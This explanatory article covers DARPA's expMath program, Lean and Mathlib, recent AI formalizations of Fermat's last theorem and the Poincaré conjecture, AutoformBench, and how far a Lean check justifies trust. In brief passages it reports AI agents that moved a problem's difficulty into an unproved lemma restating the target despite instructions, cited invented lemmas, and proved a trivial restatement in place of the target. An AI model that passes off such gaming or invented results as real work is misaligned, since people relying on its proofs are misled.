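# DARPA's expMath program and the Lean proof assistant and Mathlib library

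## What is expMath, and what does it need Lean and Mathlib for?

Exponentiating Mathematics, or expMath, is a three-year research program of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the arm of the US defense department that funds high-risk research. The program aims to develop an AI "co-author" for pure mathematics that proposes intermediate results on the way to a theorem, proves them, and explains the proofs in ordinary mathematical language. DARPA called for proposals in April 2025 and chose thirteen university teams in March 2026.

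Language models can write proofs that read well but are wrong, so expMath depends on proof assistants, software that checks proofs mechanically. The main one is Lean, a programming language in which definitions, theorems and proofs are all written as code. Leonardo de Moura launched Lean at Microsoft Research in 2013, according to the *Introduction* to The Lean Language Reference, the official manual. The current major version is Lean 4.

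### One theorem in Lean

Here is a complete theorem with its proof:

```lean
theorem my_add_comm (a b : ℕ) : a + b = b + a := Nat.add_comm a b
```

It proves that two natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on) give the same sum in either order. The word `theorem` is followed by the result's name, `my_add_comm`, and `(a b : ℕ)` introduces two arbitrary natural numbers. The statement, `a + b = b + a`, is between the next colon and `:=`, and everything after `:=` is the proof. The proof is short because `Nat.add_comm`, an existing theorem, already establishes the result for all pairs of natural numbers, and the line applies it to `a` and `b`.

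Lean treats a statement as a type and a proof as an object of that type, much as 7 is an object of the type ℕ. To check a proof, a small core program called the kernel works out the type of the object after `:=` and compares it with the statement. Here `Nat.add_comm a b` has the type `a + b = b + a`, which matches the statement, so Lean accepts the proof. `Nat.add_comm b a` would instead be a proof of `b + a = a + b`. A human reader would accept that too, but Lean would report an error.

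People seldom write long proofs in this raw form. They use tactics, which are programs that build the proof object for them. For example, `by omega` calls an arithmetic tactic that would also work for the proof above. Tactics can be complicated and have bugs, but the kernel checks whatever they produce, so The Lean Language Reference states that such bugs "do not threaten the soundness of Lean as a whole". This makes Lean attractive for AI, because a model can guess freely as long as the kernel checks the guess.

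The placeholder `sorry` stands in for a proof that nobody has written yet:

```lean
theorem step (a b : ℕ) : a + b = b + a := sorry

theorem goal (a b c : ℕ) : (a + b) * c = (b + a) * c := by
  rw [step a b]
```

Lean accepts both theorems, with a warning on the first. The second uses `step` to rewrite `a + b` as `b + a`. This works even though `step` has no proof, because when Lean applies a theorem it uses only its statement, as Kyle Miller explained in a thread in the Zulip Chat Archive (2024), the record of the Lean community's discussions. So a mathematician can split a theorem into lemmas (intermediate results), mark each lemma `sorry`, and have Lean confirm that the lemmas would be enough to prove the theorem before proving any of them.

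However, an unfinished proof that uses `sorry` can look finished. `sorry` relies on an axiom called `sorryAx`, from which anything follows. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* warns that blue check marks appear beside a proved theorem even when a result it depends on contains a `sorry`. The command `#print axioms goal` lists every axiom the theorem `goal` rests on, including `sorryAx` if the proof depends on a `sorry`. A finished proof should depend on nothing beyond three standard axioms.

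The kernel also can't check faithfulness, which is whether a formal statement matches the intended one. If the first example had mistakenly stated `a + b = a + b`, the kernel would accept a one-word proof, even though the theorem named `my_add_comm` would not state that addition is commutative. Somebody has to read the statement to check that it is faithful.

### Mathlib

The theorem about addition needed only one earlier result, but research mathematics needs thousands. It needs definitions first, because nobody can state a theorem about partial differential equations in Lean until somebody has defined derivatives, function spaces and the rest in code. Lean users keep these definitions and results in Mathlib, a community-run, open-source library. In an August talk, *Introduction to Mathlib*, Rothgang (2026) counted 285,000 theorems and 135,000 definitions, many of them generated automatically.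 Mathlib had 770 contributors and 60 reviewers, 28 of whom were maintainers who could accept new material.

Mathlib's contributors deliberately keep everything in one library. Rothgang explained that any part of mathematics may turn out to be useful in combination with any other, so the parts have to be compatible. If two projects define the same object differently, a theorem from the first does not apply in the second until someone proves that the definitions agree. The whole library can still be re-checked despite its size. Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "mathlib"* publicly compares programs that check Lean proofs independently of the official kernel. It uses a 112-million-line export of all of Mathlib, which the fastest program checks in 63 seconds.

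What happens when a definition is missing is easiest to see in an example from expMath itself. Patel, Arturi and colleagues (2026), in *Lea*, describe an AI tool that the program's New York University team built for writing Lean proofs. They tested it on an identity about partitions, which are the ways of writing a number as a sum of positive whole numbers, regardless of order. Draw the partition 4 + 3 + 1 as rows of four, three and one dots. The largest square of dots that fits in the top left corner, its Durfee square, has side 2. Removing those four dots leaves rows of two and one to the right of the square and a single dot below it. Every partition comes apart in this way, into a square of side s, a remainder on the right with at most s rows, and a remainder below whose rows have length at most s. Counting the pieces gives, with p(n) for the number of partitions of n:

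```
sum over n of p(n) X^n  =  sum over s of  X^(s²) / ((1 − X)(1 − X²) ⋯ (1 − X^s))²
```

The X^(s²) accounts for the square. The product in the denominator appears twice, once for each remainder.

Mathlib already had a definition of partitions and a general form of Euler's classical formula for counting them, but it had no Durfee squares. The outline above is enough for a human reader, but in Lean somebody had to define the square and prove the many small facts that are obvious from the picture. The mathematician supplied the outline in a few chat messages, and Lea, running on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, wrote the Lean code over three sessions. The mathematician sent 28 messages in total, mostly to confirm a definition or an approach the tool had proposed. Only one had to make a real correction, after a sub-agent near the end proved a trivial restatement of an earlier lemma instead of its target.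 Patel and colleagues add that the result would still need cleaning up before it could be added to Mathlib. This is a single case study of a classical identity, by the people who built the tool. It shows how the work divides between library, machine and mathematician, but gives little evidence of how often the tool succeeds.

### What DARPA asked for

The program's founding document is DARPA's solicitation of 30 April 2025, *Exponentiating Mathematics (expMath)* (2025). In it, DARPA attributed slow progress in mathematics to two causes. Breaking a problem into useful lemmas is laborious manual work that draws on a mathematician's knowledge and experience. Proving the lemmas is also slow, and proofs that look complete may have gaps. DARPA's example was Andrew Wiles's first proof of Fermat's last theorem, which took more than a year of further work to repair. Formalization, which means writing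 statements and proofs in a language such as Lean, could help in theory, but DARPA judged translation between ordinary mathematics and Lean "exceedingly difficult". The same phrase was still on DARPA's program page in November 2026, by which time AI had formalized entire research-level theorems.

DARPA matched a technology to each cause. "Autodecomposition" is AI that proposes the lemmas from which a theorem would follow. "Auto(in)formalization" is AI that translates ordinary mathematics into a formal language and back. In an endnote, DARPA says it uses "lemma" for any intermediate-level structure, including propositions and definitions. A system that does everything DARPA describes would therefore sometimes have to invent a missing concept, as someone had to do with the Durfee square in Lean. Inventing a good definition is arguably harder than proving a given statement.

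The program has two technical areas. Teams in Technical Area 1 (TA1) build the AI tools, and teams in Technical Area 2 (TA2) evaluate them. No organization may work in both, so none evaluates its own tools. The program lasts 36 months, with an evaluation every six months, and TA1 teams give their integrated software to the evaluators about a month before each one. DARPA also "highly encouraged" open-source development under liberal licenses such as Apache or MIT. It did not require this, but reviewers were to consider how far a proposal's intellectual-property terms would let other researchers build on the results.

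DARPA narrowed the scope further in its *Exponentiating Mathematics (expMath) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) for prospective applicants, dated a week before the solicitation. The program covers only pure, proof-based mathematics, and applying the work to software verification earns no credit. TA1 teams find their own training data, and TA2 teams test them on separate data. DARPA had no plan to drop teams partway through.

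### The missing-lemma test

For the evaluations, DARPA proposed removing one or more lemmas from a research paper and asking the AI to restore them. The AI would have to come up with each missing lemma or an equivalent, formalize it, prove it, and state the proof in natural language.

The partition identity illustrates the task, although it is not one of DARPA's test items. Its proof needs the fact that the two kinds of remainder are equally numerous: for any s and m, m has as many partitions into at most s parts as it has into parts no larger than s. (For m = 3 and s = 2, the first kind are 3 and 2 + 1, and the second are 2 + 1 and 1 + 1 + 1.) If that sentence were deleted from the paper, the system would first have to notice the gap and conjecture the equality. It would then have to state the equality in Lean, using Mathlib's definition of a partition or building its own, and produce a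 proof that the kernel accepts. Finally, it would have to tell the reader why the equality holds, which takes one line: reflecting the diagram of dots across its diagonal turns its rows into columns.

Of these four steps, Lean's kernel can fully check only the proof. Lean can help with the first step by confirming that a proposed lemma closes the gap, provided that someone has formalized the surrounding argument. But a system may return a different lemma that also closes the gap, and an evaluator must then decide whether the two are equivalent. For the second step, Lean can confirm that the formal statement is well formed, but not that it is faithful. Lean cannot check the plain-language explanation at all. An evaluator who wanted to run this test on thousands of papers could therefore grade only the proofs automatically and reliably, and would need human judges or another AI for the other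 three steps.

Language models train on published papers, so a system might recall a deleted lemma instead of working it out. DARPA required every TA2 proposal to include a plan for testing on lemmas outside the training data, but let applicants choose the method.

The target for TA1 systems is to correctly predict and prove lemmas in 90% of the evaluation problems, in a hundredth of the time a graduate student needs to work out the same solutions by hand. If a lemma takes the student 50 hours, the machine would have to finish in half an hour. DARPA's answers mention human subjects only as a way to establish this comparison of speed. TA2's target is precision of estimation per unit of resource, which amounts to learning as much as possible about the tools for the money spent on testing them.

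DARPA told evaluators to cover three fields and attached a famous problem to each: partial differential equations (Navier–Stokes), number theory (the Riemann hypothesis, then still open) and computational complexity (P versus NP). The problems only illustrate the fields; the test material ranges from introductory graduate textbooks through advanced monographs to selected research papers. This matters for Lean because Mathlib may lack definitions that papers in these fields use.

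DARPA wanted systems that interact with mathematicians in natural language while being "grounded in formalized proofs", so expMath needs a proof assistant, but it doesn't have to be Lean. The solicitation gives Lean as an example of a theorem-proving language, also mentions Isabelle, an older proof assistant, and allows any technical approach. It does not name Mathlib, though a team that chooses Lean will need Mathlib from the first day.

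"Improved understanding, not mere technical correctness, drives mathematics forward", DARPA wrote. It did not regard formal checking as the goal, and it wanted lemmas general enough to carry over to new problems. The numerical targets only partly reflect this aim. They reward restoring and proving a lemma quickly, and correctness is the part of the aim that Lean makes easy to measure. As written, they give no extra credit for a lemma that improves understanding of the subject over one that barely fills the gap.

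### The thirteen teams

DARPA lists eleven TA1 teams: Caltech, Carnegie Mellon, Harvard, Johns Hopkins, MIT, New York University (NYU), Princeton, Stanford, UC Berkeley, UCLA and the University of Maryland. Cornell and UC Irvine are the two TA2 evaluators. More than 130 people attended the kickoff in Arlington, Virginia, in March 2026. Start-ups that build AI for formal mathematics, including Harmonic, Axiom and Math Inc., presented their technology there, although they are not program teams. DARPA's page now describes the goal as an "SI co-author", where SI stands for super intelligence, while the 2025 documents used "AI".

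The Los Angeles project, ALPHA, follows the solicitation closely. The computer scientist Wei Wang leads it, and the Fields medalist Terence Tao is a member, according to UCLA Samueli's *UCLA Team Awarded $5 Million DARPA Contract to Develop AI* (2026). The team plans an open-source platform that decomposes theorems, identifies lemmas and translates between natural language and formal proof. The project will work in DARPA's three fields and use Lean and Isabelle. Tao told UCLA's mathematics department that decomposing and formalizing proofs at scale could open up new ways to use the mathematical literature. This benefit would not depend on the AI finding new theorems.

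Maryland's project, GENIUS, has $2.6 million and includes two MIT professors. Its leader, Mohammad Hajiaghayi, told Maryland Today in *UMD to Lead DARPA-Funded Effort to Accelerate Mathematical Discovery With AI* that the team is recording what published proofs leave out, including experts' failed attempts and their strategies for breaking problems up, and turning it into training material. GENIUS is also meant to produce machine-verifiable proofs. If people learn from failed attempts how to break problems up well, recording those attempts is a sensible way to get data, since neither journals nor Mathlib keep them.

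NYU's team set out to automate the translation step by building an AI pipeline between Lean and LaTeX, the typesetting system in which mathematicians write their papers. NYU Tandon's *NYU to Participate in Federal Effort to Build AI Collaborator for Mathematics* estimates that translating one page by hand takes an expert between a day and several weeks. The team released its tool, Lea, as open source in November 2026. An author marks a theorem in a LaTeX document, the AI writes the Lean version, and Lea adds a status label to the document. "Formalized" means that the code compiles without `sorry`. "Verified" means that a second program has also replayed the proof through the kernel, compared the statements and checked the axioms. The third label, "audited", means that a mathematician has read the formal statement and confirmed that it expresses the intended theorem. Only a person can set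 this label, and the software removes it if the statement or anything it depends on changes.

Eduardo Teixeira, a co-principal investigator on the project, and his co-authors used Lea to check several proofs in their pure mathematics paper *Symmetric Kahane–Salem–Zygmund Inequalities and the Supremum Norm* (2026), then verified its output themselves. The same award helped pay for *LeanPRM* (2026), a project that uses Lean to train models that check proofs written in natural language. LeanPRM addresses the part of DARPA's test that Lean cannot grade directly.

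NYU's approach does not quite fit the planned evaluation. Patel and colleagues designed Lea so that a mathematician can step in while the AI is working, and they cite a survey in which two thirds of the students and researchers wanted to keep control of overall strategy and delegate the mechanical work. In its answers to applicants, DARPA had said that the evaluations "will focus on fully automated systems" and that it was not studying how people and AI work together. A tool could therefore be very useful to a mathematician and still do poorly when tested without one.

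One of the two evaluators, however, has plans that look quite different from the missing-lemma test. UC Irvine and the University of Southern California have $2.6 million over three years, and UC Irvine News' *UC Irvine, USC receive $2.6 million DARPA grant for AI* describes four-day workshops, held twice a year, at which about 20 mathematicians in small teams work on open problems with AI tools while the researchers observe. Measuring whether AI speeds up research "isn't going to look like giving it problems with known answers", the project's leader, Jesse Wolfson, said in UC Irvine's *DARPA grant for AI to drive math breakthroughs* (2026). A deleted lemma is a problem with a known answer, so the workshops come closer to what DARPA says it wants. But they are harder to score, because an open problem has no answer key and four days is a short time to make progress on one. The samples are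 also small. Six workshops make about 120 places in all, spread over three fields, and the AI tools will have changed from one workshop to the next.

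## Why was translating mathematics into Lean a bottleneck, and is it still?

Mathematicians write proofs for other mathematicians, so they leave out whatever an expert reader can fill in. In Lean, however, each step must appear in the code or be easy enough for a tactic to find, and each concept must be defined in Mathlib or in the project itself. Some pages leave out much more than others, which helps to explain why NYU Tandon's estimate for formalizing one page by hand ranges from a day to several weeks.

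expMath's program manager, Patrick Shafto, listed four challenges for large-scale formalization by AI in a February 2026 talk, *Autoformalization and the future of math and science*. One is to make sure that the formal statement means the same as the original, and another is to make sure that the formal proof really proves it. Both bear on how far to trust the result. The work of translation itself comes under what Shafto called the "informal-formal gap" and "informalization", which means turning Lean code back into mathematics that people can read.

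To show the size of the gap, Shafto took one theorem from a paper and counted 39 definitions and lemmas behind it. The paper contained only 19, not counting equations, so anyone formalizing the theorem had to supply at least 20 more. Shafto suggested training AI to fill such gaps by "progressive missing value prediction". This presumably means removing more and more of an argument and having the AI restore it, which is similar to expMath's missing-lemma test. People can fill the gaps by hand, but Shafto called doing that across the mathematical literature "prohibitive".

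### How an AI system fills the gaps

Lea, the New York University team's tool, works much like other current systems. A general-purpose language model provides the mathematical ability, and Lea adds a plan, tools and a series of checks.

The plan is a blueprint, which breaks the target theorem into lemmas and records how they depend on each other. Lean users were already writing blueprints for their own projects before AI did much of the coding. In Lea, work on a lemma can start once everything it depends on is complete, so several lemmas can be in progress at once. The main agent can hand them to sub-agents, which are separate runs of the model, each with a narrow job and a limited budget. One kind of sub-agent can only read the project and look for useful results, using Loogle, a search engine for Mathlib. Another can edit a proof and check it with Lean as often as its budget allows.

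The model then drafts the statements and the proofs. First drafts usually fail, so Lea keeps a Lean process running, sends it each edit and returns the error messages to the model, which revises the code. Code that compiles goes to the second checking program and then to the mathematician for review.

Patel and colleagues illustrate the process with a deliberately small example. An author defines "d divides n" to mean that n = dk for some k, and then claims that if d divides n, then d ≤ n. Lea writes the definition for all integers, and the author changes it to natural numbers. Lea then attempts the theorem and returns a machine-checked refutation instead of a proof. Every number divides 0, so 5 divides 0, but 5 is not at most 0. The author adds the condition that n is at least 1, and the next run succeeds. With Lean's built-in symbol for "divides", the corrected theorem could look like this:

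```lean
theorem divisor_le (d n : ℕ) (hn : 0 < n) (h : d ∣ n) : d ≤ n :=
  Nat.le_of_dvd hn h
```

`hn` and `h` stand for the two assumptions, and `Nat.le_of_dvd` is an existing theorem that needs both. Most readers of the original sentence would assume n is positive without noticing. Some of the gaps that formalization exposes are harmless omissions like this one and some are real mistakes, and nobody can tell which until they try to fill them.

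Lea's main test, the partition identity with the Durfee square, was larger, taking 38 sub-agent runs and 24.7 million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes). At the outset, Lea offered a choice between a new definition of partitions and Mathlib's, and the mathematician chose Mathlib's. The mathematician made only one real correction, to a theorem that equated the partition series with a series of Durfee-square counts but left out the explicit formula given in an earlier message. The theorem was true, so Lean would have accepted a proof of it despite the omission.

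The mathematician therefore still chose the objects and recognized when a correct theorem was not the intended one. Lea can also produce a report on how well its code matches the source, but Patel and colleagues warn that this is a self-assessment. They have not yet compared Lea with other systems in a controlled test.

### From 25,000 lines to 13 million

In April 2025, Shafto said it was "very unclear that current AI systems can succeed at this task", according to Slashdot. DARPA complained in its solicitation that AI researchers were aiming at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students, rather than at professional mathematics.

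That September the start-up Math, Inc. announced that its AI agent, Gauss, had formalized the strong prime number theorem. The ordinary theorem gives the approximate number of primes up to a given size, and the strong version also bounds the error. According to Math, Inc., the project contained about 25,000 lines and 1,100 theorems and definitions. Gauss wrote most of it, but people supplied strategies and reviewed key lemmas. In the thread that Poiroux (2025) opened about the announcement, *Math, Inc, and Gauss discussion*, one Lean user replied, "Those are some monster proof bodies". People had taken a long time to formalize the ordinary theorem. In the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026), the mathematician Alex Kontorovich describes software engineers volunteering a few hours at weekends to prove one goal at a time, until a workshop group finished the rest in five eight-hour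 days.

By February 2026 Gauss was working on Maryna Viazovska's theorems about the densest way to pack equal spheres in 8 and 24 dimensions. Math, Inc. (2026) reported that the human team had estimated the 8-dimensional case would take six more months with existing tools. For 24 dimensions, Gauss started from the published paper alone and finished in two weeks, producing around 120,000 lines. But Math, Inc.'s Auguste Poiroux told Scientific American that Lean still lacked the building blocks for many areas, and that the company could not yet formalize proofs in those areas.

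DARPA had used Fermat's last theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2, as an example of how slow checking can be. In August, a team of agents running an internal Claude model proved it in Lean in 11 days, Anthropic announced on 4 September. The proof has 13 million lines and 29,500 theorems, and the agents produced about six billion tokens in writing it. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, people occasionally set priorities, but the only Lean they wrote was the one-line statement of the goal. The agents built on Mathlib and adapted 106 files from two earlier human projects.

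Anthropic's first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform from a Columbia University group, DAPLab (2026), which keeps every statement in a single linked structure. Agents could see which theorems were needed next and search plain-language descriptions of existing ones. Other agents usually checked that a new statement was true before anyone tried to prove it, and they caught several false ones early. Progress was hard to predict, even for the agents. On the morning of the fifth day, their plan allowed one to three weeks for the rest of a major ingredient, a theorem of Barry Mazur, and they finished it that evening.

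Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who has a five-year, £1 million grant to formalize Fermat's last theorem, compiled the code and confirmed that Lean accepts it. He reported in *FLT* (2026), on his blog Xena, that it takes nearly 20 times as long to compile as Mathlib on a 96-core machine. He thought the project showed essentially nothing new about the mathematics, which number theorists already trusted, but a great deal about what AI could now formalize.

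The Poincaré conjecture came next, in October. It states that any finite three-dimensional space without boundary in which every loop can shrink to a point is topologically a three-dimensional sphere. Grigori Perelman had proved it in 2002 and 2003. *An AI-Assisted Formalization of the Poincaré Conjecture* (Zhang, Delaval and colleagues, 2026) describes how a group led from Peking University formalized the proof with commercially available models. The main phase took just over two weeks and produced 3.2 million lines. AI subscriptions and rented servers cost about $25,000, excluding salaries.

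Those two weeks followed months of preparation. From May the group had tried to formalize the background chapter by chapter, producing about 500,000 lines whose quality disappointed them. In September they started again with 90 milestones, each a precise Lean statement with its definitions, which mathematicians reviewed before or during the proof work. The mathematicians also helped when agents got stuck. In one case, the agents could not apply an existing theorem because it covered only complete spaces, while the proof needed a local version. A mathematician identified the missing argument and supplied references, which allowed the agents to continue.

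Humans did not review the intermediate statements in the Fermat project, but its conclusion is no less secure. If the kernel accepts the whole proof and the final statement is right, the theorem holds even if an intermediate lemma differs in meaning from the textbook version. In the Poincaré project, reviewing the milestones helped people find problems sooner and made the code more likely to be reusable.

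Line counts exaggerate the growth in the amount of mathematics. About 2.5 million of the Fermat lines are automatically generated boilerplate, and Zhang and colleagues could remove 400,000 lines from their project without affecting the final theorem. But what people had to do has changed a lot. Lance Fortnow wrote on the theoretical computer science blog Computational Complexity (2026) that nobody needs to write Lean code any more because AI can generate it.

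### AutoformBench

Headline projects have applied AI to famous theorems with the help of dedicated teams. In *AutoformBench*, Arnal, Rammal and colleagues (2026) tested models on 341 less famous tasks from 24 advanced sources, mostly university courses, choosing theorems that Mathlib does not directly cover. Human experts wrote each statement in Lean, along with the definitions it needed, and left the proofs as `sorry`. The models had the textbook's proof, a search tool for Mathlib and the ability to run Lean, with a limit of $200 per task and no internet access. A task counted as solved only if the proof passed both Lean's kernel and an independent checker, and the original statement was unchanged.

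The nine models came out between May and September 2026. The table gives their overall scores and results on three courses in the fields DARPA named for expMath.

| Model | All tasks (341) | Number theory (24) | Partial differential equations (8) | Theory of computation (8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 281 | 18 | 8 | 7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 211 | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 201 | 8 | 7 | 4 |
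| Claude Fable 5 | 181 | 5 | 7 | 4 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 180 | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 179 | 5 | 7 | 4 |
| Kimi K3 | 165 | 5 | 7 | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 152 | 3 | 6 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 150 | 3 | 6 | 4 |

All nine models solved the same 129 tasks, and 59 tasks were solved by none of them. The samples for single fields are small, and results vary within a field. For example, GPT-6 Astra solved only 11 of 27 tasks from a course on elliptic curves, a central topic in number theory. Still, Astra solved seven of the eight tasks from a course by Michael Sipser, whose textbook DARPA's solicitation had named as an example of graduate-level material.

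Arnal and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is building the definitions and lemmas that Mathlib lacks, and that the branch of mathematics matters less. Astra introduced new definitions in 73% of its solutions, and 94% of its proof code was supporting material rather than proofs of the target statements. The more code Astra needed for a task, the fewer of the other models solved it. The 94% figure probably overstates how much theory was missing, because any long proof in Lean is easier to write as a series of lemmas. The chosen tasks also required models to build some supporting material. But the link between length and difficulty suggests that models fail most often when a theorem is far from what Mathlib already contains.

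The benchmark also measured how much models depend on trying again. On 230 tasks with a single missing proof, GPT-5.6 Sol solved six when it had one attempt and no tools, and 163 when it could run Lean and revise its work. In a smaller test, removing the specialized Mathlib search made almost no difference, but removing every means of running Lean cut Sol's score from about 43 of 72 tasks to four. Reliable error messages seem to help current models more than a good search engine does.

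The textbook's written proofs hardly helped. Claude Opus 5 solved 204 tasks with them and 200 without them. The material is apparently familiar enough that models can fill the gaps or find another proof by themselves. That might not hold for new research, where the argument could exist only in the paper.

### What is left of the bottleneck

AI has largely removed the slow work of writing Lean by hand for well-documented proofs. In February 2026, Shafto called the cost of formalizing the literature prohibitive. By October, $25,000 covered the computing for one of the most demanding proofs in geometry, though not the experts who guided it. AI does not yet succeed routinely even on course material, since the best model failed on 60 of the 341 tasks in AutoformBench. The benchmark also doesn't test the whole translation, because human experts had already written the statements.

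Missing definitions now slow projects down more than they stop them. Perelman's proof depends on geometric analysis that Mathlib mostly lacked, and the agents built what they needed. This can take a lot of work. The project followed a book by Morgan and Tian, which mentions in an opening footnote the classical result that spaces of this kind can be given a smooth structure. Formalizing the theory behind that result took about 650,000 lines. Other projects can't simply reuse such work. Anthropic acknowledges that its Fermat code is not in a form Mathlib would accept, and Zhang and colleagues still have to reorganize theirs into a usable library. Until somebody does this, the next team may have to build similar foundations again.

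There is much less evidence of progress on informalization. A model can easily paraphrase Lean code line by line, but the result would be nearly as hard to follow as the code. In the partition example, the Lean proof has to spell out why reflecting the diagram works, but a good explanation has to omit most of that detail. In the Fermat proof, the 29,500 theorems depend on another 533,000 small lemmas, and only a tiny fraction of them would help a reader understand why the theorem is true.

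Anthropic published a written walk-through alongside the code and does not think a formal proof should replace a readable one. Buzzard's own project is meant to produce an interactive document for exploring the modern proof, and he wrote on his Xena blog that he did not expect Anthropic to make one. For Fermat's last theorem, at least, readers can turn to thirty years of books and papers. The Poincaré code is a harder case because the agents did not always follow the book, and Zhang and colleagues have yet to work out whether the departures contain useful new arguments. When an AI finds its own proof, there may be no earlier account to read. DARPA wants expMath's systems to explain such proofs in ordinary language, but AutoformBench grades only the Lean code.

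## How far does a Lean check justify trust in AI-generated mathematics?

In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers at once. A referee can spend months on a single paper, so journals could not review them all as fast as AI had written them. Kevin Buzzard notes in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena, 2026) that a sign error has since led to the retraction of three of the papers, none of which came with Lean code.

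Many AI-generated proofs are wrong. Google DeepMind graded 200 AI solutions to problems posed by Paul Erdős and found only 6.5% "meaningfully correct", according to *LeanMarathon* (2026), which describes a system for formalizing research papers. Lean's kernel applies the same rules to every step, whoever wrote it, so a reader can accept a theorem without knowing its author or reading its proof, provided they trust the kernel and understand the statement.

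### An unreliable generator with a reliable checker

*Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) tries this on open problems. In its basic agent, copies of the language model Gemini 3.1 Pro work separately on a Lean file that has `sorry` in place of the proof. Like Lea, each copy revises its code in response to Lean's error messages, and if it runs out of turns, it leaves notes for the next attempt.

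The full-featured agent adds a shared pool of partial proofs and AlphaProof, a specialized system that tries to prove or disprove individual subgoals. Lean can't measure how promising a partial proof is, so a cheaper model ranks them by plausibility, clarity and novelty, and the agent mostly builds on the higher-ranked ones.

The full agent attempted 353 open Erdős problems that people had already stated in Lean. It solved nine, at a few hundred dollars each, and two of those had been open for 56 years. It also attempted 492 conjectures from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), which Gemini had translated into Lean. Human reviewers accepted 44 of the results as correctly formalized and new.

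These success rates are low, but the failures wasted little time because unfinished proofs did not pass. In a sample of failed attempts, the agent often put the whole difficulty into one unproved lemma that restated the target, even when told not to. In other cases it relied on lemmas that it described as established results, but Tsoukalas and colleagues found that it had made them up. In an ordinary paper, a referee would have had to track down each of these lemmas.

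The cost per solved problem leaves out the money spent on the other 344 problems. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives a cost that includes failed attempts. With a fixed budget of $300 for each of 68 open problems, four models solved none and a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two, at roughly $10,000 per solution.

The full agent's elaborate design mattered less than Tsoukalas and colleagues expected. The basic agent also solved all nine problems that the full agent had solved. The full agent was two to five times cheaper on two of the hardest but only about half as cost-efficient on most of the others. AlphaProof alone and the basic agent with smaller models solved none. A strong general model with Lean's error messages was apparently enough to solve these problems. However, the comparison used only those nine, so it can't show how many problems the basic agent would have solved by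 itself.

### The kernel and its logic

Lean has had soundness bugs, which are faults that could let the kernel accept a false proof, and it may have others that nobody has found. The usual protection is to run the proof through several checkers written by different people in different programming languages. A false proof would then pass only if it exploited a fault in every checker.

Several checkers could still agree on a false result if the rules they all apply were inconsistent. Thomas Hales addresses this worry in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales 2026), a guest post on Terence Tao's blog. Hales proved the Kepler conjecture about packing spheres in three dimensions. Because the proof relied on computer calculations that were hard to verify by hand, he and his collaborators spent years formalizing it, which took about 20 work-years by his count.

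Hales starts with Russell's paradox of 1901. The set of all sets that are not elements of themselves would have to both contain itself and not contain itself. Mathematicians avoided the paradox in two ways. Zermelo's set theory restricts which sets exist, while type theory, on which Lean is based, makes writing down the paradoxical set a syntax error. Hales then cites Benjamin Werner's 1997 result that standard set theory can be encoded in the kind of type theory Lean uses, and that a version of that type theory can be encoded in set theory, provided that one adds axioms for very large infinite sets called inaccessible cardinals.

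Mathematicians who already trust set theory need to accept only a little more to trust Lean's logic. A contradiction in that logic would cause a crisis well beyond Lean. For anyone deciding whether to believe an AI-generated proof, I would rank this risk well below the others, because an error in the theorem's formal statement is far more likely.

### The axioms and the definitions

If `#print axioms` lists anything beyond Lean's three standard axioms, the proof depends on that extra assumption being true. Some extra axioms come from a legitimate Lean feature that runs long calculations as compiled code, which is fast but requires trust in the compiler. Since version 4.29, each such calculation appears in the list as its own axiom, according to The Lean Language Reference. Independent checkers can't confirm these calculations, so a proof that has to meet the highest standard must avoid them.

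Definitions are harder to check because no command can verify that they are right. If a theorem uses only Mathlib's definitions, experts have already reviewed them. But Xena describes a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, that needs more than 10,000 lines of code on top of Mathlib.

Another of Buzzard's examples is the classification of finite simple groups, the theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. The start-up Axiom announced a Lean proof of it in an AI-generated library. The definitions that matter take up about 5,600 lines and include those of the sporadic groups, which fit no general pattern. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked these definitions carefully. He thought the best evidence for the statement's correctness was that Axiom's system had managed to prove it.

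A successful proof is good evidence that the definitions do not leave out a real sporadic group, but not that they are narrow enough. If the code defined one of these groups incorrectly, the real group would probably be missing from the list, making the theorem false and impossible to prove. But a definition that was too broad and let in extra groups would make the theorem easier to prove.

### A worked example: Fermat's last theorem

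The same asymmetry affects statements. Fermat's last theorem is about positive whole numbers, but Lean's ℕ includes 0. If someone states the theorem for all natural numbers, it is false, because 0ⁿ + 0ⁿ = 0ⁿ. Xena uses this example to show that Lean will accept a false statement as well formed. Lean can also prove that it is false:

```lean
import Mathlib

theorem naive_fermat_false :
    ¬ ∀ a b c n : ℕ, 2 < n → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n := by
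  intro h
  exact h 0 0 0 3 (by norm_num) (by norm_num)
```

The proof assumes the naive version, calls it `h`, and applies it to a = b = c = 0 and n = 3. The two `norm_num` calls prove that 2 < 3 and that 0³ + 0³ = 0³, which contradicts `h`. This mistake is fairly safe, because no AI can produce a valid proof of the naive version.

Now suppose that the author rules out zero by requiring 0 < a, assumes that a is smaller than b, and means to add the harmless condition 1 < b but types it backwards:

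```lean
theorem fermat_empty (a b c n : ℕ) (hn : 2 < n)
    (ha : 0 < a) (hab : a < b) (hb : b < 1) :
    a^n + b^n ≠ c^n := by
  exfalso
  omega
```

No b can be larger than a positive whole number and also less than 1, so the hypotheses contradict each other, and anything follows from a contradiction. `exfalso` sets aside the claim about powers, and `omega` finds the contradiction in the inequalities. The proof is valid, it needs no unusual axioms, and every correct checker will accept it. But it proves nothing about Fermat's last theorem, because no numbers satisfy its hypotheses.

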